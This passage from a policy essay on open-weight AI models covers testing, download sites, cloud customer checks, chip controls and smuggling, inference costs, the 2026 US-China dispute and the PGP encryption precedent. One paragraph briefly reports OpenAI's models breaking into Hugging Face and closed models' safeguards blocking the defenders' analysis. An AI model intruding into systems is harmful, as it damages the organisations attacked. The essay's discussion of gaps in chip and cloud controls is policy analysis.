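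Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might, at least on biological weapons, because it has its own reasons to fear them. A purely American test would stop American developers, but not Chinese ones, from publishing a dangerous model.

Testers also have to judge open weights more strictly than a hosted model. A developer can later restrict a dangerous ability that testers missed in a hosted model, but users who download K3 keep any such ability for good. Testers also have to anticipate new software that could turn a mediocre model into a capable agent years after its release.

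A model's capability also depends on how much inference it uses. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the presumption would not apply to this model. Ansari compared the EU's threshold with American and British ones and found that none placed any duty on inference. Ord recommends that regulators assess models on the assumption that users will spend heavily on each task. A test that stops after a few thousand tokens could easily miss capabilities that an attacker would find by running the model for longer.

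### Download sites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites. One of them, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). These sites can require an account, remove a dangerous model or warn users that a version contains malicious code. These measures help careful users and stop some casual users from downloading dangerous models.

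Removing a model from a download site does little once other copies exist. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta never regained control of them. A download site that removed K3 couldn't recall the existing copies either, and its staff can't easily spot a dangerous model among millions of others if someone has altered and renamed it.

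Cloud companies are better placed to control these models because many users of open weights have no suitable machine and must rent one. A rule could require these companies to identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do. Researchers whose work Ansari reviews argue that cloud companies could also verify what customers do and enforce limits on it. Altering a model's weights can disable controls inside the model, but not the cloud company's own checks.

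These proposals grew out of concern about training, where a customer rents thousands of chips for months. Running K3 takes only eight B300 chips, which a group could rent for about $2,100 a day at the late-November price of $10.85 an hour each. The group would look like any small software firm to the cloud company, and it could pay through a shell company or move to another host each week. Monitoring what customers do with the model would reveal more, but it would also expose patient records and newspapers' sources.

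Customer checks work best against people who are careless or already on a list. They also give the police a record to examine after an attack. They probably do little to stop a capable state, which can build its own data centre or ask a friendly company to rent one on its behalf.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have controlled both chips and weights worldwide. Eighteen close allies could have bought advanced chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could have bought hardly any. Nearly all other countries, including most low-resource states, would have faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 leading accelerators over three years, with ways to qualify for more.

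The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open weights, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting its export would achieve little if people could download a better model.

The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

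The limits would hardly have affected the installations described so far. Orders of up to about 1,700 leading accelerators didn't count towards a country's limit, and a government's four K3 servers contain 32. The rule would have restrained a country that wanted to build a large AI industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, but a ministry or a small army could have bought what it needed. Chip controls strict enough to stop a hostile group from getting eight accelerators would also have to stop universities and hospitals from getting them.

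### Smuggling and location checks

Smuggling weakens chip controls further. Gomes cites an American case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 under falsified shipping papers. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run about 330 copies of K3 if all of them were H200s. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), by the Select Committee on China, describes legal and illegal ways China obtains what it needs for AI.

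A location check could show whether a chip is still in the country that bought it. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond,

greatest possible distance = 200 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip replies to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A server in Nairobi could therefore show that a chip sold to Kenya has not gone to China, but not which building the chip is in or which model it runs.

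A machine with no internet connection would not respond. A rule could treat a missing response as a violation, but an army with a closed network would look the same as a hospital with a broken cable. Chips already sold would stay outside the system unless they received new software.

Gomes proposes building stronger controls into the hardware, so that chips could record what they run or refuse large unapproved jobs. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee them. This might make it safer to release weights widely, but Gomes acknowledges the problems of older chips and civil liberties. Low-resource states would also object that a ministry would lose its main reason for buying chips if a foreign government could order them to stop.

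### A training site and a machine room

Governments can detect frontier training much more easily than inference. A training site with 100,000 accelerators draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, equate 100 megawatts with the electricity use of about 80,000 households. A site of that size needs a large power connection and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

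A server for K3 draws up to 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as 12 households, and fits in an ordinary machine room. A state could install 69 of them for about $37 million, and together they would draw at most about one megawatt. The three servers in the earlier example, which could read 10 million people's messages, would use about as much power as 35 households.

Kryś and colleagues point out that running open-weight models at scale still takes expensive, specialised machines, usually in central clusters, where governments can intervene. This applies to a chatbot for a whole country, but less to surveillance or hacking, for which a few machines are enough.

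Volunteers might also pool their computers in a network with no operator that a government could order to shut it down. Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. AI models need much faster links between chips than Folding@home did, so such a network would probably suit only tasks that don't need quick results.

### Procurement rules and defences in society

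Governments can refuse to buy products that contain certain models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House report recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also calls for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

Procurement rules affect only organisations that want government contracts, not criminals or rebels. But a list of the models its suppliers use would help a low-resource state, whatever its view of China. A health ministry could require every supplier to name the model in its software and report any change. The requirement would cost almost nothing, and the ministry would know what to replace if a fault were found.

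Society's defences include software updates, backups, bank checks on unusual payments and laboratories that can spot an outbreak early. They work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever it came from, but they are weakest where money and staff are short. Even rich countries have gaps. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

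Open weights can help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren describes. A poor ministry could download the same model, but it would need people who know which records to give it.

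### Ord on heavy inference

Ord argues that inference scaling makes open weights somewhat less important. If a model needs a lot of computation for every good answer, free weights are worth less because the user still has to pay for the computation. If training stopped improving models much and developers got further gains by using 100 times more inference, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, which would reduce both the benefits and the risks of open weights.

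Ord makes an exception for those who need excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as a group seeking a dangerous weapon, because they can afford to spend heavily on each task.

The table tests the argument on two earlier examples. The last column assumes that costs fall by a factor of 4.6 each year, the MIT estimate for the best-value open-weight models on science questions.

| Task | Cost at K3's list price | With 100 times more inference | Three years later |
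|---|---|---|---|
| **The clinics' questions for one day** | $1,690 | $169,000 | $1,740 |
| **Input for one simulated network attack** | $300 | $30,000 | $310 |

The health ministry could not pay $169,000 a day, but many criminal groups could spend $30,000 on a valuable target. For a time, the cost of heavy inference would therefore limit the ministry more than the attackers. The higher cost would disappear for both after about three years, with a range of two to six years across the MIT interval.

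Leicht also argues, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, that expensive inference helps prevent misuse in the short term, because attackers have to go through a few large providers, but that this protection ends as costs fall. Leicht worries that lawmakers will write permanent exemptions for open models while the danger looks small. Governments might also use the same period to set up surveillance of AI users and then keep it.

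Ord argues that inference doesn't need one enormous site, so more companies in more places can supply it. He expects this to weaken customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls. Heavy inference may make open weights less useful for a few years, but it may also make their use harder to police.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The House investigation began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Moonshot's announcement of K3 in July made the subject a public dispute. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials who had previously tried to impose a de facto ban on foreign open models were trying again.

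Senior officials then accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though his company had reason to complain.

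On July 24, Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind the open-weights letter, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid early restrictions and argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend but Anthropic did not. Many signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build products on open models, so they stand to gain from the policy they recommend.

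Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from limits on open ones, though the testing Amodei proposed would also apply to Anthropic's models.

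In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report followed on November 20. The two chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

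China may restrict its models before the United States does. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options range from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech that month, but also for security and control, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not decided how to balance them.

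Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the copies already downloaded would keep working, but the best new option would be Amazon's weaker Ergo.

### The case for limits

Supporters of limits cite the capabilities of the newest open models. The House report includes an American developer's finding that Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But Epoch AI's broader cyber index ranks GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview, so the two may be equally capable only on some tasks.

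CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. This argument is strong when the targets are poorly defended. A ministry that hasn't updated its software in two years is as vulnerable to an attacker using a six-month-old model as to one using the newest model.

The other concern is dependence on the supplier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free Chinese weights to Huawei's strategy abroad, in which the supplier gives away one part and sells everything around it. A ministry can limit this risk by keeping its own data and testing replacements, as Sunbird did when it moved between Alibaba's and Google's models. Limiting the risk would be harder for a ministry that bought the model, cloud and support from one company.

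### The case against limits

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move risk instead of reducing it. Few countries in the Global South have the hardware to train models, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI of their own. If they lose that route, some users will turn to unofficial copies, and others to foreign clouds or providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI.

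The evidence for this is suggestive. Chip smuggling shows that buyers evade controls, but the controls may still have reduced the total number of chips that reached China. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that employees evade bans, but not that use would have been lower or safer if employers had allowed the tools. A better test would measure total use, including use through unofficial channels, before and after a restriction.

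Gomes's argument is most convincing as a case for offering users something in exchange for accepting monitoring. At K3's list price, hosted access for the thousand clinics costs about $420,000 a year, so donors could fund the same service in 50 countries for $21 million a year. Some ministries would accept the monitoring that came with it, but dissidents, armies and anyone with something to hide would not.

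In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban covers. If the US government barred American companies from using Chinese models, criminals would be unaffected, as Amodei points out. If it barred American cloud companies from hosting them, a Zambian ministry that rented servers from one would have to move, possibly to a Chinese host. A US ban on downloads would leave the files available elsewhere.

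A ban could also do harm in the United States. Bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, according to a Brookings article that compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Restricting American open models would be worse for American influence, according to a Just Security article, because countries that can't afford closed models would build on Chinese models instead.

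Most of these objections apply to bans on use. They are weaker against a rule that developers must test their most capable models and withhold the few that would help someone cause mass deaths. The clinics would lose nothing under such a rule, since nurses don't need a model that can design a virus. It would work only if China enforced it too.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control published software before. Until 1996, it treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. The newsletter polispandit calls this the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights.

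In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in early 1996. Supporters later printed PGP's code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

Companies that wanted to sell abroad had to weaken the encryption in their products. The export versions of web browsers used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In January 1997, a student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. Foreign companies sold products with stronger encryption. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Some websites still accepted the weak keys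 in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this.

Open weights resemble PGP in that nobody can recall the copies, foreign developers offer substitutes, and controls fall mainly on people who obey the law. The legal comparison is less certain. A court might protect weights less than source code, because nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion numbers and learn from them as a programmer can from source code. Even if weights count as speech, the government could regulate them to some extent.

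The largest difference between PGP and K3 is the hardware they need. PGP could run on an ordinary home computer and still produce encryption that governments could not break, while K3 needs an expensive server with chips from very few suppliers. A government that can't stop a group from downloading K3 may still be able to delay the group's purchase of a server, notice a large order or persuade a cloud company to turn the group away.

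That advantage shrinks as small models improve. Once a model with a dangerous ability can run on a single gaming graphics card, chip controls can do little to restrict it, and governments have to rely on earlier testing and on the defences of the people it could harm.
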